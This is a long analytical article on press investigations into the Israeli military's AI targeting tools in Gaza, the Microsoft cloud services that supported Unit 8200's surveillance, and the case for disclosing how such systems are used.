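# Press investigations of the Israeli military's AI in Gaza and the case for disclosure

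## How the Israeli military's AI tools work, and what the Washington Post revealed

The Israeli military, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), used artificial intelligence in the Gaza war to help choose what and whom to bomb. The war followed an attack on 7 October 2023, in which fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 250. From December 2024, the Washington Post, the Associated Press, and the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, published investigations of these tools and the American cloud services that supported them.

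Much of the story concerns Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, which intercepts and analyses communications and came to store some of them on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The unit has long maintained a target bank, a list of places and people approved for attack. Two programs help to fill it. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) combines the output of many algorithms to suggest targets, chiefly buildings and other sites. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Both are decision-support systems, which rank information and make recommendations while a person formally decides. Under the laws of war, whoever approves a strike must also judge its proportionality, meaning whether the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

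Outsiders knew a fair amount before the Post's article. In November 2023, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They described target files that listed how many civilians a strike would probably kill, and general orders such as "Collateral Damage 5", which authorised every strike expected to kill five or fewer civilians. *‘Lavender’*, by the journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), then revealed the second program. Six intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a bombing, and that they knew that about one marking in ten was wrong. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted operators when a marked man entered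 his family's home. The IDF told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people cleared for attack.

### The evidence behind the Post's investigation

Elizabeth Dwoskin's *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (2024) examined the inner workings of Unit 8200 and a decade of its history. The Washington Post published it on 29 December 2024, and the NZ Herald reprinted it. Dwoskin interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and obtained documents. Many of them withheld their names; in Israel it is a crime to describe military technology without government approval.

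Dwoskin did not tie the claims about wartime practice to particular documents, so they depend on the reliability of the people who made them. The article usually gives the number of people behind each claim. Five people described the lawyer's role in approving a target, two described a relaxed wartime rule on checking Lavender, and one soldier described attacks on people whom nobody had checked.

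### From the data pool to the target bank

The process of identifying a target began in a single intelligence database that the military calls "the pool". Before the pool existed, intelligence units seldom shared what they had with soldiers in the field, and communication failures in the 2006 war against Hezbollah in Lebanon persuaded the military to change that. The process drew on intercepted calls and messages, satellite and drone imagery, readings from underground seismic sensors, social media profiles, phone numbers and lists of known contacts.

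Hundreds of separate algorithms, each built for a narrow purpose, then searched this material. Engineers trained one to search thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas fighters used to conceal digging for a buried rocket. A former officer told Dwoskin that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. The programs fed their estimates into an umbrella system, the Gospel, which gave analysts who queried it the coordinates of suspected tunnels, rockets and other sites.

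Lavender made estimates about people, and its method is better documented. Human Rights Watch (2024) studied a February 2023 talk by the head of AI at Unit 8200 and concluded that the tool in the talk was either Lavender or a program with the same technology. The technique is positive-unlabelled learning. Developers start with a list of people whom the military suspects of belonging to an armed group. Everyone else is unlabelled, meaning only that nobody has classified them. The algorithm looks for traits that the listed people share and scores the rest by how closely they match. Officers choose the score above which they will treat a person as a possible target. A lower threshold yields more names and generally more mistakes.

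Three people gave Dwoskin examples of what could raise a score: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequently changing address or phone number, and appearing in Hamas files that had been captured or otherwise obtained. Frequent changes of address or phone number look like especially weak evidence in wartime. According to UN figures cited by +972 Magazine, 1.7 million people in Gaza had fled their homes by late November 2023, so a trait that might have set a fugitive apart in 2021 had become ordinary. Developers also lack a confirmed list of people who are not militants, so they cannot directly measure how often the program misidentifies someone as a militant.

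The IDF disputes this whole description, and told the Guardian that it does not use any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That denial is hard to reconcile with what Colonel Yoav, who ran Unit 8200's AI centre, had told a public conference at Tel Aviv University. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* quotes him describing a working system that finds "dangerous people" from a list of people already incriminated. He said it did in seconds a job that had once taken hundreds of investigators several weeks. He may have meant a program other than Lavender, but the IDF's denial covers any such program.

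After the prediction, a person must corroborate the recommendation with separate intelligence before acting on it. Three people told Dwoskin that, under the older practice, analysts had to confirm a finding with at least two independent sources and keep the entry up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then reviewed the proposed target for compliance with international law before it could enter the bank.

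According to the military's public account (IDF, 2024), first issued in June 2024 and last revised in October 2026, an operational commander decides whether to strike a target in the bank. The commander, who may not be the analyst who found the target, must weigh the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike individually.

### What changed during the war

The target bank ran low early in the war. The +972 Magazine investigation helps explain why. In 2014, the air force attacked 100 to 200 targets a day, and after three weeks it had nothing of military value left to hit. This time, the military announced that it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. Two people told Dwoskin that commanders turned to the Gospel to refill the bank and keep the campaign going without a break.

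About 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock, and many of them vetted recommendations from the Gospel and Lavender. One check could take three minutes or five hours. As an illustration, if all 300 did nothing but check the 37,000 names that Abraham reported, they would need about 77 eight-hour days at five hours a name, but less than one day at three minutes a name.

The military also loosened its rules on corroboration. Two people said that at the start of the war it cut the requirement for confirming a Lavender prediction from two pieces of human-derived intelligence to one. Another person said that at certain times soldiers had to confirm only that the target was male. The soldier already mentioned, an intelligence officer, told Dwoskin that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. One of these sources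 thought that halving the work was acceptable in a war, but said "the problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work."

Checking that a target is male is a very weak test, because it catches the program's mistake when it picks out a woman but passes every man it has wrongly identified as a fighter. Officers who spoke to Abraham had described the same check eight months earlier, which makes it more likely that the practice was real. But because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell whether the two journalists spoke to some of the same people. Later testimony has the same limitation. *NAZA*, a Guardian-produced documentary, presents 24 anonymous Israeli military and intelligence witnesses, but according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), it also draws on the earlier investigations.

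The soldier in Dwoskin's reporting also said that, to locate people whom Lavender had flagged, the military obtained live photographs of the inside of homes, by a method he would not describe, and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members. The matches seemed accurate to him, but some soldiers worried that even a correct match didn't show whether a man was still an active member of the group, which corroboration was also supposed to cover. Other people in the photographs might have been relatives, and he said commanders accepted that the strike would kill them too.

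The permitted number of civilian deaths also rose. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, told Dwoskin that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for one high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, put the ratio in the Gaza war at about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member, and the New York Times reported 20. All of these were changes in the rules of use, the instructions people set for using a program, including its thresholds, checks and permitted harm, and none required new software. The same version of Lavender would have had very different effects under the 2014 rules.

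### The occupancy formula

According to Dwoskin's article, the soldier's unit received an order to estimate civilian casualties for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Its analysts were told to divide the number of people now in a district by the number estimated to live there. They estimated how many people were there by counting the mobile phones connecting to a nearby cell tower. The result was shown as a traffic light. Green meant an occupancy of 25% or less, which was low enough to send the case to a commander, who would decide whether to bomb.

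Some invented numbers show how the formula behaves. Take a district with 10,000 estimated residents where analysts count 2,000 phones:

2,000 ÷ 10,000 = 20%

The light is green. Now suppose that 40% of the people still there have no working phone and that each of the others carries exactly one. The 2,000 phones then represent 60% of those present:

2,000 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 3,333 people, and 3,333 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 33%

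The district is well over the threshold, but the light is still green. In general, true occupancy equals measured occupancy divided by the share of people who have a working phone. With a reading of 20%, true occupancy exceeds 25% if more than one person in five lacks a working phone. A better algorithm would not have fixed this error, which comes from simple arithmetic rather than machine learning.

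The 40% figure is probably not far-fetched. Human Rights Watch noted that Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before the war, or roughly one for every two of its little over two million people. Israel then cut the power lines, Gaza's only power station ran out of fuel, and bombing wrecked much of the phone network. The soldier objected that the formula left out phones that were switched off or out of battery, and children who had never had one. The formula could also err in the other direction, since some people carry two phones.

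The military's population estimates may also have been unreliable. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the military's evacuation website, apparently published by mistake, that divided Gaza into 620 blocks. The population figures in the data matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the data for, but they resembled press descriptions of its system for monitoring evacuation.

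Another problem does not depend on phones. Dwoskin reported that the formula applied to a district and the light to a building, but the article does not explain how analysts got from one to the other. If they applied the district's figure to each building, they could miss a full building in a district with a low average. If the 10,000 hypothetical residents lived in 100 buildings of 100 people each, an occupancy of 20% could mean 20 people in every building, or 20 full buildings and 80 empty ones. Even if a single building's occupancy were correctly measured at 25%, 25 people would still be inside.

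The account comes from one soldier in one unit, so it is unclear how widely the military used this method. Two other people told Dwoskin that casualty estimates combined phone signals with image recognition on drone footage, which should be better than using phone signals alone. The IDF also told the Guardian that it used various methods to make its assessments as accurate as possible. The soldier said that without the software, the military might have used an older method, phoning people to see whether they were at home, which would have taken far longer but given the military more information.

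### The dispute inside Unit 8200

Officers had been arguing about these tools for years before the war. Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021, was the leading advocate. In a book he wrote under a pen name during a sabbatical in Washington, he argued that AI would remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, and could replace 80% of the intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign languages within five years. Former commanders met to share their worry about what two people called a "religious attitude toward AI" in the unit. Sariel declined to comment to Dwoskin.

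Some of the concern was about accuracy. Two former senior military leaders said an internal audit had found that some of the Arabic-language tools failed to understand important slang, and two people described an audit in which a language program performed worse than a human officer. In Dwoskin's best-known example, the software could not tell whether *batikh*, watermelon, meant the fruit or a bomb, for which Hamas operatives often used it as code. The Jerusalem Post's summary of the article attributed this finding to the audit, but in the text carried by the NZ Herald it comes from one person's recollection of the unit's earlier experiments. That recollection is good evidence that the problem existed at some point, but weaker evidence about the tools in use by 2023.

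A second complaint was that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a person or an algorithm had produced a finding. Analysts, by contrast, could click through to the information behind a prediction. "Everything was treated as the same," said a former senior official, who doubted that even the person who prepared the report knew the difference. This seems to be the more serious of the two complaints, because a commander who knows that a program is poor at slang can discount its findings only if the report gives their source.

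According to three people, Sariel and other intelligence leaders cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders they thought resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. One person said that 60% of the unit's employees held engineering and technical jobs by 7 October 2023, double the share a decade earlier. Junior analysts had once been free to bypass their bosses and warn top commanders directly. Two former senior leaders told Dwoskin that the emphasis on technology weakened this practice, and that this was a significant reason the 7 October attack came as a surprise. They pointed to an analyst who had uncovered Hamas's plan for breaking into Israel but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time.

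This last claim deserves some caution. Several of the critics were former commanders with a stake in who takes the blame for the worst intelligence failure in Israel's recent history, and blaming a successor's reforms suits them. Their example also supports the claim less than they suggest. An analyst found the plan, so the unit still had people able to find it, and senior officers can ignore a junior colleague with or without software.

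Other evidence supports the critics in part. Lawfare cited a former Unit 8200 official who said the organisation had strayed from analysis towards new technology and feeding a joint pool of information. In March 2025 an analysis listed in Ynetnews' *Military Intelligence Directorate* reported that the directorate's own inquiry had found failures of imagination, a poor understanding of radical Islamic culture, and groupthink. Of these, only the poor understanding of radical Islamic culture has an obvious connection with the loss of linguists. The military has since acted as though that loss was real. The Japan Times reported in 2025 that military intelligence planned to rely less on technology and to revive an Arabic-language recruitment programme in high schools. The Jerusalem Post reported that every intelligence soldier, including Unit 8200's cyber specialists, would study Islam and half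 would study Arabic. Even if the unit needed more people who understood Gaza, AI may not have caused the failure.

### The military's reply

The military told Dwoskin that claims that its use of AI endangers lives were "off the mark". It argued that the process becomes more accurate as it gets better at compiling information, and that the tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians. An intelligence official added that an officer must sign off on every recommendation and that no tool makes decisions by itself. In its longer account, the IDF also says that an analyst must independently examine the basis of each suggestion, that an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and that nobody may identify a target based on the Gospel or Lavender alone.

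There is a reasonable case for these tools, since an analyst who can see every relevant intercept and photograph together ought to make fewer mistakes than one who sees a fraction of them. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, whom the military briefed on its AI in 2021, told Dwoskin that identifying enemy capabilities faster leads to a shorter war with fewer casualties. But the written rules do not contradict the soldiers' accounts of people who skipped the checks, or did them so quickly that they could have learned almost nothing. An officer could have signed off in either case.

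Sebastian Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion essay in +972 Magazine, raises a different objection, which would hold even if every officer followed the procedure. He argues that attacks are judged one at a time under the laws of war, and that when software supplies targets by the thousand, we learn very little about the total number of dead from knowing that a person approved each one. He also thinks that greater precision in a single strike can make commanders more willing to order many more. Whether this happened in Gaza depends on how many of the strikes the military would have carried out without the software, and nobody outside the military has the figures to determine that.

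Mimran, the former legal adviser, believes that Western militaries must adopt AI to keep up with rivals such as China. He called AI a "game-changer" for the pace of the war but said he did not think it was one for quality. The military maintains that AI improved both. Neither its statement to the Post nor its longer account includes an error rate for either program or the number of recommendations that analysts reviewed and rejected.

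## What the AP, the Guardian and +972 reported about Microsoft, and what Microsoft confirmed

The Israeli military built the Gospel and Lavender itself, but when the ground invasion of Gaza began in late October 2023, demand overwhelmed its servers and it turned to commercial cloud companies for storage, processing power and AI tools. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, the head of its central computing unit, described this at a conference near Tel Aviv in July 2024, with the logos of Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's cloud services on the screen behind her. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* quotes her on the "wonderful world of cloud providers". Reporters spent much of 2025 investigating what the military did with these services, and they learned the most about Microsoft.

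### The AP's figures

*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) presents the results of an Associated Press (AP) investigation, published in February 2025. The Irish Examiner's longer version, *US-made AI empowers Israel's warfare*, gives more of the evidence. The reporters interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, three of them reserve intelligence officers, and more than a dozen current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Most spoke anonymously. The reporters also reviewed internal company data and documents, which record how much the military bought and stored. The AP relied mainly on the officers for its account of how the military used the services.

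According to the company data, the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the 7 October attack. By July 2024 the military had doubled the data it kept on Microsoft's servers, to more than 13.6 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). One document described a three-year, $133 million contract with Israel's defence ministry, which made the ministry Microsoft's second-largest military customer, after the United States. The contract began in 2021, so its value is not evidence of wartime growth.

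The 200-fold rise is the most quoted of these figures and probably the least informative, because the AP did not give the starting amount. If, hypothetically, the military had been translating ten hours of recordings a week, a 200-fold rise would bring that to 2,000 hours, which 50 people could listen to in a 40-hour week. If it had started from 1,000 hours, the listening would take 5,000 people. The storage figure is a smaller multiple, but it implies that the military added nearly seven petabytes in less than a year.

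A month before the AP's report, *Microsoft deepened ties with Israeli military to provide tech support* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) gave a smaller multiple. The joint investigation for the Guardian, +972 and Local Call drew on leaked records from the defence ministry and Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. In those records, monthly use of Azure's machine-learning tools was 64 times higher at the end of March 2024 than in September 2023. The two figures may both be right, because the multiple depends on the baseline. If usage in March was 192 units, that would be 64 times a baseline of three and 192 times a baseline of one, so a quiet week before the attack could explain the whole difference. The two teams may also have counted different products.

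The January records contain more detail about what the military bought. According to +972 Magazine, translation made up about half of the average monthly consumption of AI services in the first year of the war, and OpenAI's GPT-4 model about a quarter. The rest included speech-to-text and document-analysis tools. About a third of the purchases were for "air-gapped" systems, which are not connected to the internet or other public networks. That makes intelligence or combat use more likely, but the records do not show what any unit did with the tools, or whether GPT-4 ran on the isolated systems.

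Microsoft's customers included Ofek, the air force unit that manages target banks. Davies and Abraham specify that Ofek used the company's communications and messaging systems during the offensive. This is a much weaker finding than the use of a language model would be, and a reader who saw only a list of customers could easily infer too much from Ofek's presence on it.

OpenAI told both teams that it had no partnership with the Israeli military. That is consistent with the records, since the military bought the models through Azure. The military began buying GPT-4 in August 2023, when OpenAI's terms still prohibited "military and warfare" uses, a ban that lasted until January 2024. It is unclear whether the ban applied to customers who bought the model from Microsoft.

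### How an intercepted call could reach a targeting system

An intelligence officer who works with the systems described the process to the AP. The military gathers phone calls, texts and audio messages through mass surveillance and compiles them in Azure, where software transcribes and translates them. Officers can search the text for particular terms and patterns. Azure can, for example, find passages in which people give each other directions, and an officer can cross-reference these with the military's own AI systems to pinpoint a location. Officers can also check information from the targeting systems against the stored text.

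On this account, commercial software prepared evidence that the military's programs and analysts then used. The company data do not identify the OpenAI models involved or show that any of them selected a target. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told the AP that this was the first confirmation that commercial AI models were "directly being used in warfare". The officer's description supports her if "directly" includes processing intelligence, but it doesn't show that a commercial model recommended a strike.

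Serious errors can still occur when the evidence is prepared. One intelligence officer told the AP that he had seen targeting mistakes based on faulty machine translation of Arabic into Hebrew. A person's profile lists the time of each intercepted call and the names and numbers of those on it, but an analyst must take an extra step to hear the recording or read a translation. The officer also said the system had misidentified a list of high school students as potential militants. A second soldier said AI might flag a house because its owner has links to Hamas, even if the owner lives elsewhere.

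The military says an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated conversation used to identify a target. That check should catch most bad translations if the reviewer listens to the recording, but the officer's account suggests that it sometimes failed. An officer told the AP that Lavender's rankings draw partly on intercepted calls. If an analyst then corroborates a high score with the translation of one of those calls, a single mistranslation could both raise the score and appear to confirm it. The AP did not report a case of this, but nothing in the process the officers described would rule it out.

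It is also unclear whether the mistranslations came from OpenAI's software or the military's own. The AP noted that Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes and translates speech, can produce text that nobody said, but the AP's data do not show that the military used it. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 joint report with the Guardian and Local Call, says that Unit 8200 has its own translation tools. The AP could not establish whether AI had contributed to the one strike it investigated closely, which killed three girls and their grandmother in Lebanon.

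The March report was mainly about a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that Unit 8200 was training on intercepted Palestinian conversations. OpenAI had refused the unit direct access to its model for use on an offline system, and the models then available handled only formal Arabic, not the spoken dialects. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who presented himself as the project's leader, had described it in a public lecture, and three Israeli security sources confirmed that it existed. One source put the training material at 100 billion words. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether it had entered use. Training such a model gives an intelligence agency a reason to keep calls that contain no intelligence. A security source said even a call asking someone to come outside was "gold"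 for this purpose, because written records of spoken Arabic are so scarce.

### The calls stored in Azure

On 6 August 2025 the three outlets reported that Unit 8200 was storing a vast number of Palestinians' calls in a segregated area of Azure, in a system that began operating in 2022. The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* and +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* report the same investigation, so neither independently confirms the other. Both draw on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli military intelligence.

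The documents give the strongest evidence about the business relationship. They include records of a meeting in late 2021 at Microsoft's headquarters between Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. The unit planned to move as much as 70% of its data, including secret and top secret material, into Azure. According to one record, Nadella suggested beginning with certain "workloads" and moving gradually towards 70%. Microsoft said that Nadella attended only the last ten minutes and that no one discussed what the data contained.

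Sariel does not appear to have mentioned phone calls at the meeting. Other documents suggest that Microsoft's engineers understood that the data would contain raw intelligence, including audio files. The claim that some employees in Israel knew more comes from the interviews. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," one source said of a customer that had run out of room for its audio files. The source may be right, but was inferring what colleagues must have realised, and the remark does not show what anyone in the United States knew.

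According to the sources, the unit could previously keep the calls of tens of thousands of people it had already marked as suspects. With the extra storage on Azure, it could record calls across the population, keep them for about a month, or longer if needed, and go back to the earlier conversations of anyone who later became of interest. The system's first focus was the West Bank. Several sources said it had prevented attacks on Israelis. Others said officers searched it for an excuse when they wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, and some in the unit claimed it had supplied material for blackmail.

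"A million calls an hour" was a slogan inside the unit, not a measurement, and +972 describes it as the project's goal. Around the clock, that rate would mean 24 million calls a day, or almost five for every person in Gaza and the West Bank. The reporters themselves claimed that the system stored millions of calls a day.

According to the leaked files, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in July 2025, with smaller amounts held elsewhere. The Guardian equated this to about 200 million hours of audio, but both it and +972 said that some of the data might belong to units other than Unit 8200. A rough calculation supports their caution. A million calls an hour, kept for 30 days, would come to 720 million calls. If the Dutch servers held nothing else, the calls would have averaged nearly 17 minutes, which seems far too long. Either the unit was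 keeping many calls for more than a month, or much of the data was something else.

The evidence linking the stored calls to airstrikes is testimony rather than documents. Three Unit 8200 sources said that the calls had helped the military prepare deadly strikes in Gaza, and sources from the unit said that officers had used them to research and identify bombing targets. One said that when officers planned a strike on someone in a crowded area, they would examine the calls of people nearby. The Guardian does not say what they were looking for. They might have been confirming where the target was or trying to find out who else would die, and the second use could in principle improve a proportionality judgement. The accounts of three people with knowledge of the system are reasonable evidence that it played a part in targeting, but they don't establish how many strikes it was used for or whether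 the calls changed any decision.

### "No evidence", and the military's denial

Three months earlier, in May, Microsoft (2025) had confirmed that it supplied Israel's defence ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI services, including translation. It also said that it had given the Israeli government limited emergency support after 7 October to help rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. Microsoft said that an internal review and an outside firm had together interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, and had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza.

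Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025), in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*, wrote that Microsoft's statement appeared to be its first public acknowledgement of its deep involvement in the war. They added that Microsoft had not named the outside firm or released its report, and would not say whether the Israeli military had been consulted for either review.

Microsoft's finding of "no evidence" is limited by what its reviewers could see. The company said that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on clouds that other companies provide. If the air-gapped systems in the January records ran on the military's own machines, the reviewers may have been unable to see much of the military's AI use. The review also found no breach of Microsoft's terms of service, but the company's next inquiry led it to cut off some of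 the ministry's services.

When the August report appeared, Microsoft said that its work with Unit 8200 had been about cybersecurity and that it had never been aware of the unit using its services to surveil civilians or collect their calls. The Israeli military first replied that it worked with companies under "legally supervised agreements". After publication, it thanked Microsoft for help with cybersecurity but denied that the company was working, or had ever worked, with it "on the storage or processing of data".

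Taken literally, the military's statement contradicts Microsoft's statement from May, since a cloud service stores data and a translation service processes it. The military may have meant something narrower, perhaps that it rented the equipment and Microsoft's staff never handled the contents, but that would not contradict the substance of the report. On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling, saying that the Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations".

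### What the second review found

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees the result on 25 September 2025 in a message titled *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that the company had found evidence that supported "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, and he named two: the defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled certain subscriptions held by a unit of the ministry, including cloud storage and AI services.

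The Guardian's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Microsoft had notified Israeli officials of a breach of its terms of service, because Unit 8200 had kept the surveillance data on Azure. Smith did not name the unit or say outright that it had broken the rules. The rule in question prohibits mass surveillance of civilians, so Microsoft could enforce it without deciding whether the recordings had helped anyone choose a target.

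The reviewers could not determine whether the military had used the stored calls in targeting. Citing its customers' privacy, Microsoft did not let them open anything the ministry had stored, and they worked from the company's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Such records can show who paid for a service, how much storage they filled and what employees wrote about it, but not whose voice is on a recording or whether an officer listened to it before a strike. Even the recordings would not have settled the question, because someone would still have had to match them to target files on the military's own systems. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

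The withdrawal did not delete the archive. Press reports at the time said Unit 8200 planned to move it to Amazon's cloud. +972 and Local Call had reported in 2024 that the military was already storing some intelligence from the mass surveillance of Gaza on Amazon's servers.

### Developments in 2026

In May 2026 Alon Haimovich left Microsoft after four years as head of its Israeli business. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that he left after an internal investigation into the subsidiary's work with the defence ministry, and that several managers in its governance department left too. The investigators had summoned Haimovich over a claim that local management had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft would not comment beyond announcing the departure, so the reason for it comes from unnamed sources. Globes also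 cited estimates that defence units had already moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. Both sides reportedly still wanted to renew the ministry's contract at the end of 2026, on a smaller scale.

On 4 June 2026 Microsoft published its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which it called its final update. The summary says that Covington had finished its work and that its factual findings "remain the same". It adds that Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms, but does not say how the ministry responded. It confirms that neither Microsoft nor Covington ever accessed the ministry's content. The summary neither repeats nor withdraws Microsoft's May 2025 statement that there was no evidence of harm.

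Most of the document concerns future practice. Microsoft promised to review national security contracts more strictly before signing them, and to check periodically whether its policies still fit when a project or the political situation changes. It also promised employees clearer guidance and an anonymous reporting channel, and said it would look more closely at how it manages staff who hold security clearances from foreign governments. That last measure seems to respond to a problem described in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026). Sources familiar with the inquiry said that some employees in Tel Aviv had felt torn between their duties to the company and their support for the military. The summary does not mention the departures in Israel. Microsoft also did not publish Covington's full findings, which rights groups were still demanding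 in December 2026, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

Israel's Justice Ministry warned in 2022 that storing data in Europe could expose cloud companies to human rights lawsuits there. i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026) reported that two advocacy groups, Ekō and The Rights Forum, filed a complaint with the Dutch data protection authority on 7 December 2026. They allege, based on internal records from a Microsoft whistleblower, that a data centre at Middenmeer processes Palestinians' personal data for an Israeli government app. According to Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026), Palestinians need the app to request permits for work, medical care or family visits, and some must confirm their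 return to the West Bank with a location-tagged selfie. The complaint concerns permits, not airstrikes or the archive of calls. Microsoft said it would answer the regulator's questions and that, for data protection reasons, it does not monitor what its customers run on its servers.

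## The case for telling the public how the systems are used

The AP, the Post, the Guardian and +972 reported what the military and its suppliers had kept hidden and who refused to answer, but they did not argue for a policy. The AP's article, for example, never calls on the military to publish anything. The case for disclosure comes mostly from human rights groups, lawyers and commentators who have drawn on this reporting.

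Each investigation shows that somebody lacked important information. Dwoskin found that commanders could not tell whether a program had produced a finding, and the public knew even less. The AP wrote about relatives of the dead and employees of the suppliers. According to the Irish Examiner's version of the AP article, Microsoft's 40-page responsible AI report for 2024 did not mention the company's military contracts. The Guardian and +972 showed that a supplier might not know what it was storing, and that the Netherlands could host an archive of intercepted calls without the Dutch public knowing. These people need different things. A commander needs to know the source of a finding before a strike, and a bereaved family needs an explanation afterwards, which the military could give without publishing it.

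### The strike on the Hijazi family's car

In November 2023 Hoda Hijazi was driving her mother and her three daughters, Rimas, 14, Taline, 12, and Liane, 10, away from the fighting between Israel and Hezbollah on the Lebanese border. Before they left, the adults had sent the girls outside to play, hoping that any Israeli drone watching the house would notice there were children in the group. Hijazi's uncle, a radio journalist named Samir Ayoub, drove alongside in his own car. They heard a drone very low overhead, and soon afterwards an airstrike hit Hijazi's car, which went down a slope and burst into flames. Ayoub pulled Hijazi out, but her mother and all three girls died.

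Shortly before the strike, a shop's security camera filmed the family loading jugs of water into the car. The family says this proves that Israeli drones should have seen the women and children. The footage shows that they were in plain view at the shop, but it doesn't show where any drone's camera was pointed. The next day the military released its own video of the strike among similar images, with a statement that its jets had "struck just over 450 Hamas targets". The AP matched the road in the video to satellite images of the place where the girls died, 1.7 km from the shop.

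An Israeli intelligence officer told the AP that AI had helped pinpoint every target in the previous three years. In this case, he said, it had probably pinpointed a house, and other intelligence could have placed a person there. At some point the car left the house, and people in the target room would have decided to strike. Earlier faulty information might have flagged the wrong house, or the military might have hit the wrong vehicle. He seems to have been inferring what had probably happened, rather than describing a file he had read. A second source, who did know about the strike, confirmed in a message that it was a mistake but did not elaborate.

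A military spokesperson denied that the military had used AI systems during the airstrike itself, but refused to say whether AI had helped select the target or whether it had been wrong. The denial is compatible with everything the officer suggested, since a program that flags a house does so before the aircraft fires. The military also said that officials had examined the incident and expressed "sorrow for the outcome", so it probably has some record of what went wrong. The girls' father, Mahmoud Adnan Chour, an engineer who was away at the time, told the AP that he could not stop asking why the plane chose that car.

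### What families and lawyers would need to know

States have a duty to provide a remedy when they violate people's rights. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks between states in Geneva, argues that they cannot fulfil this duty unless the design and use of military AI are transparent. In the Hijazi case, for example, Chour does not know whom to accuse, or of what. If bad data marked the wrong house, responsibility may lie with whoever maintained the data and whoever accepted the recommendation, but if the military followed the wrong car, AI may have played no part.

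A state is responsible for an unlawful attack whatever tools it used, so a family may be able to bring a claim without knowing about the software. But the laws of war judge commanders on the information they had when they ordered the attack, not on the outcome, and only the military holds the record of that information. Even if the military disclosed it, the family might get only an explanation unless they also had a way to seek redress. Human Rights Watch recommends accessible mechanisms for redress as a separate measure.

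Outsiders would need the rules of use to judge whether the military used a program lawfully in general. Soldiers must presume that people are civilians unless they have adequate grounds to think otherwise, so an officer who sets Lavender's threshold helps decide how much doubt the military will accept. In its 2024 study, Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used its digital tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. The study's main legal conclusion was therefore conditional: Israeli forces would be violating the laws of war if soldiers acted on the tools' recommendations without enough scrutiny and civilians were harmed as a result.

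International law researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and computer scientist Rainer Rehak reached a less conditional conclusion in a paper published in June 2026. They discussed it with the German news site netzpolitik.org in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). The article's introduction says that using such software leads to systematic violations of international law. In Woodcock and Rehak's account, Lavender scores people by their statistical "likeness" to a few confirmed militants, and everyone above the threshold becomes a target.

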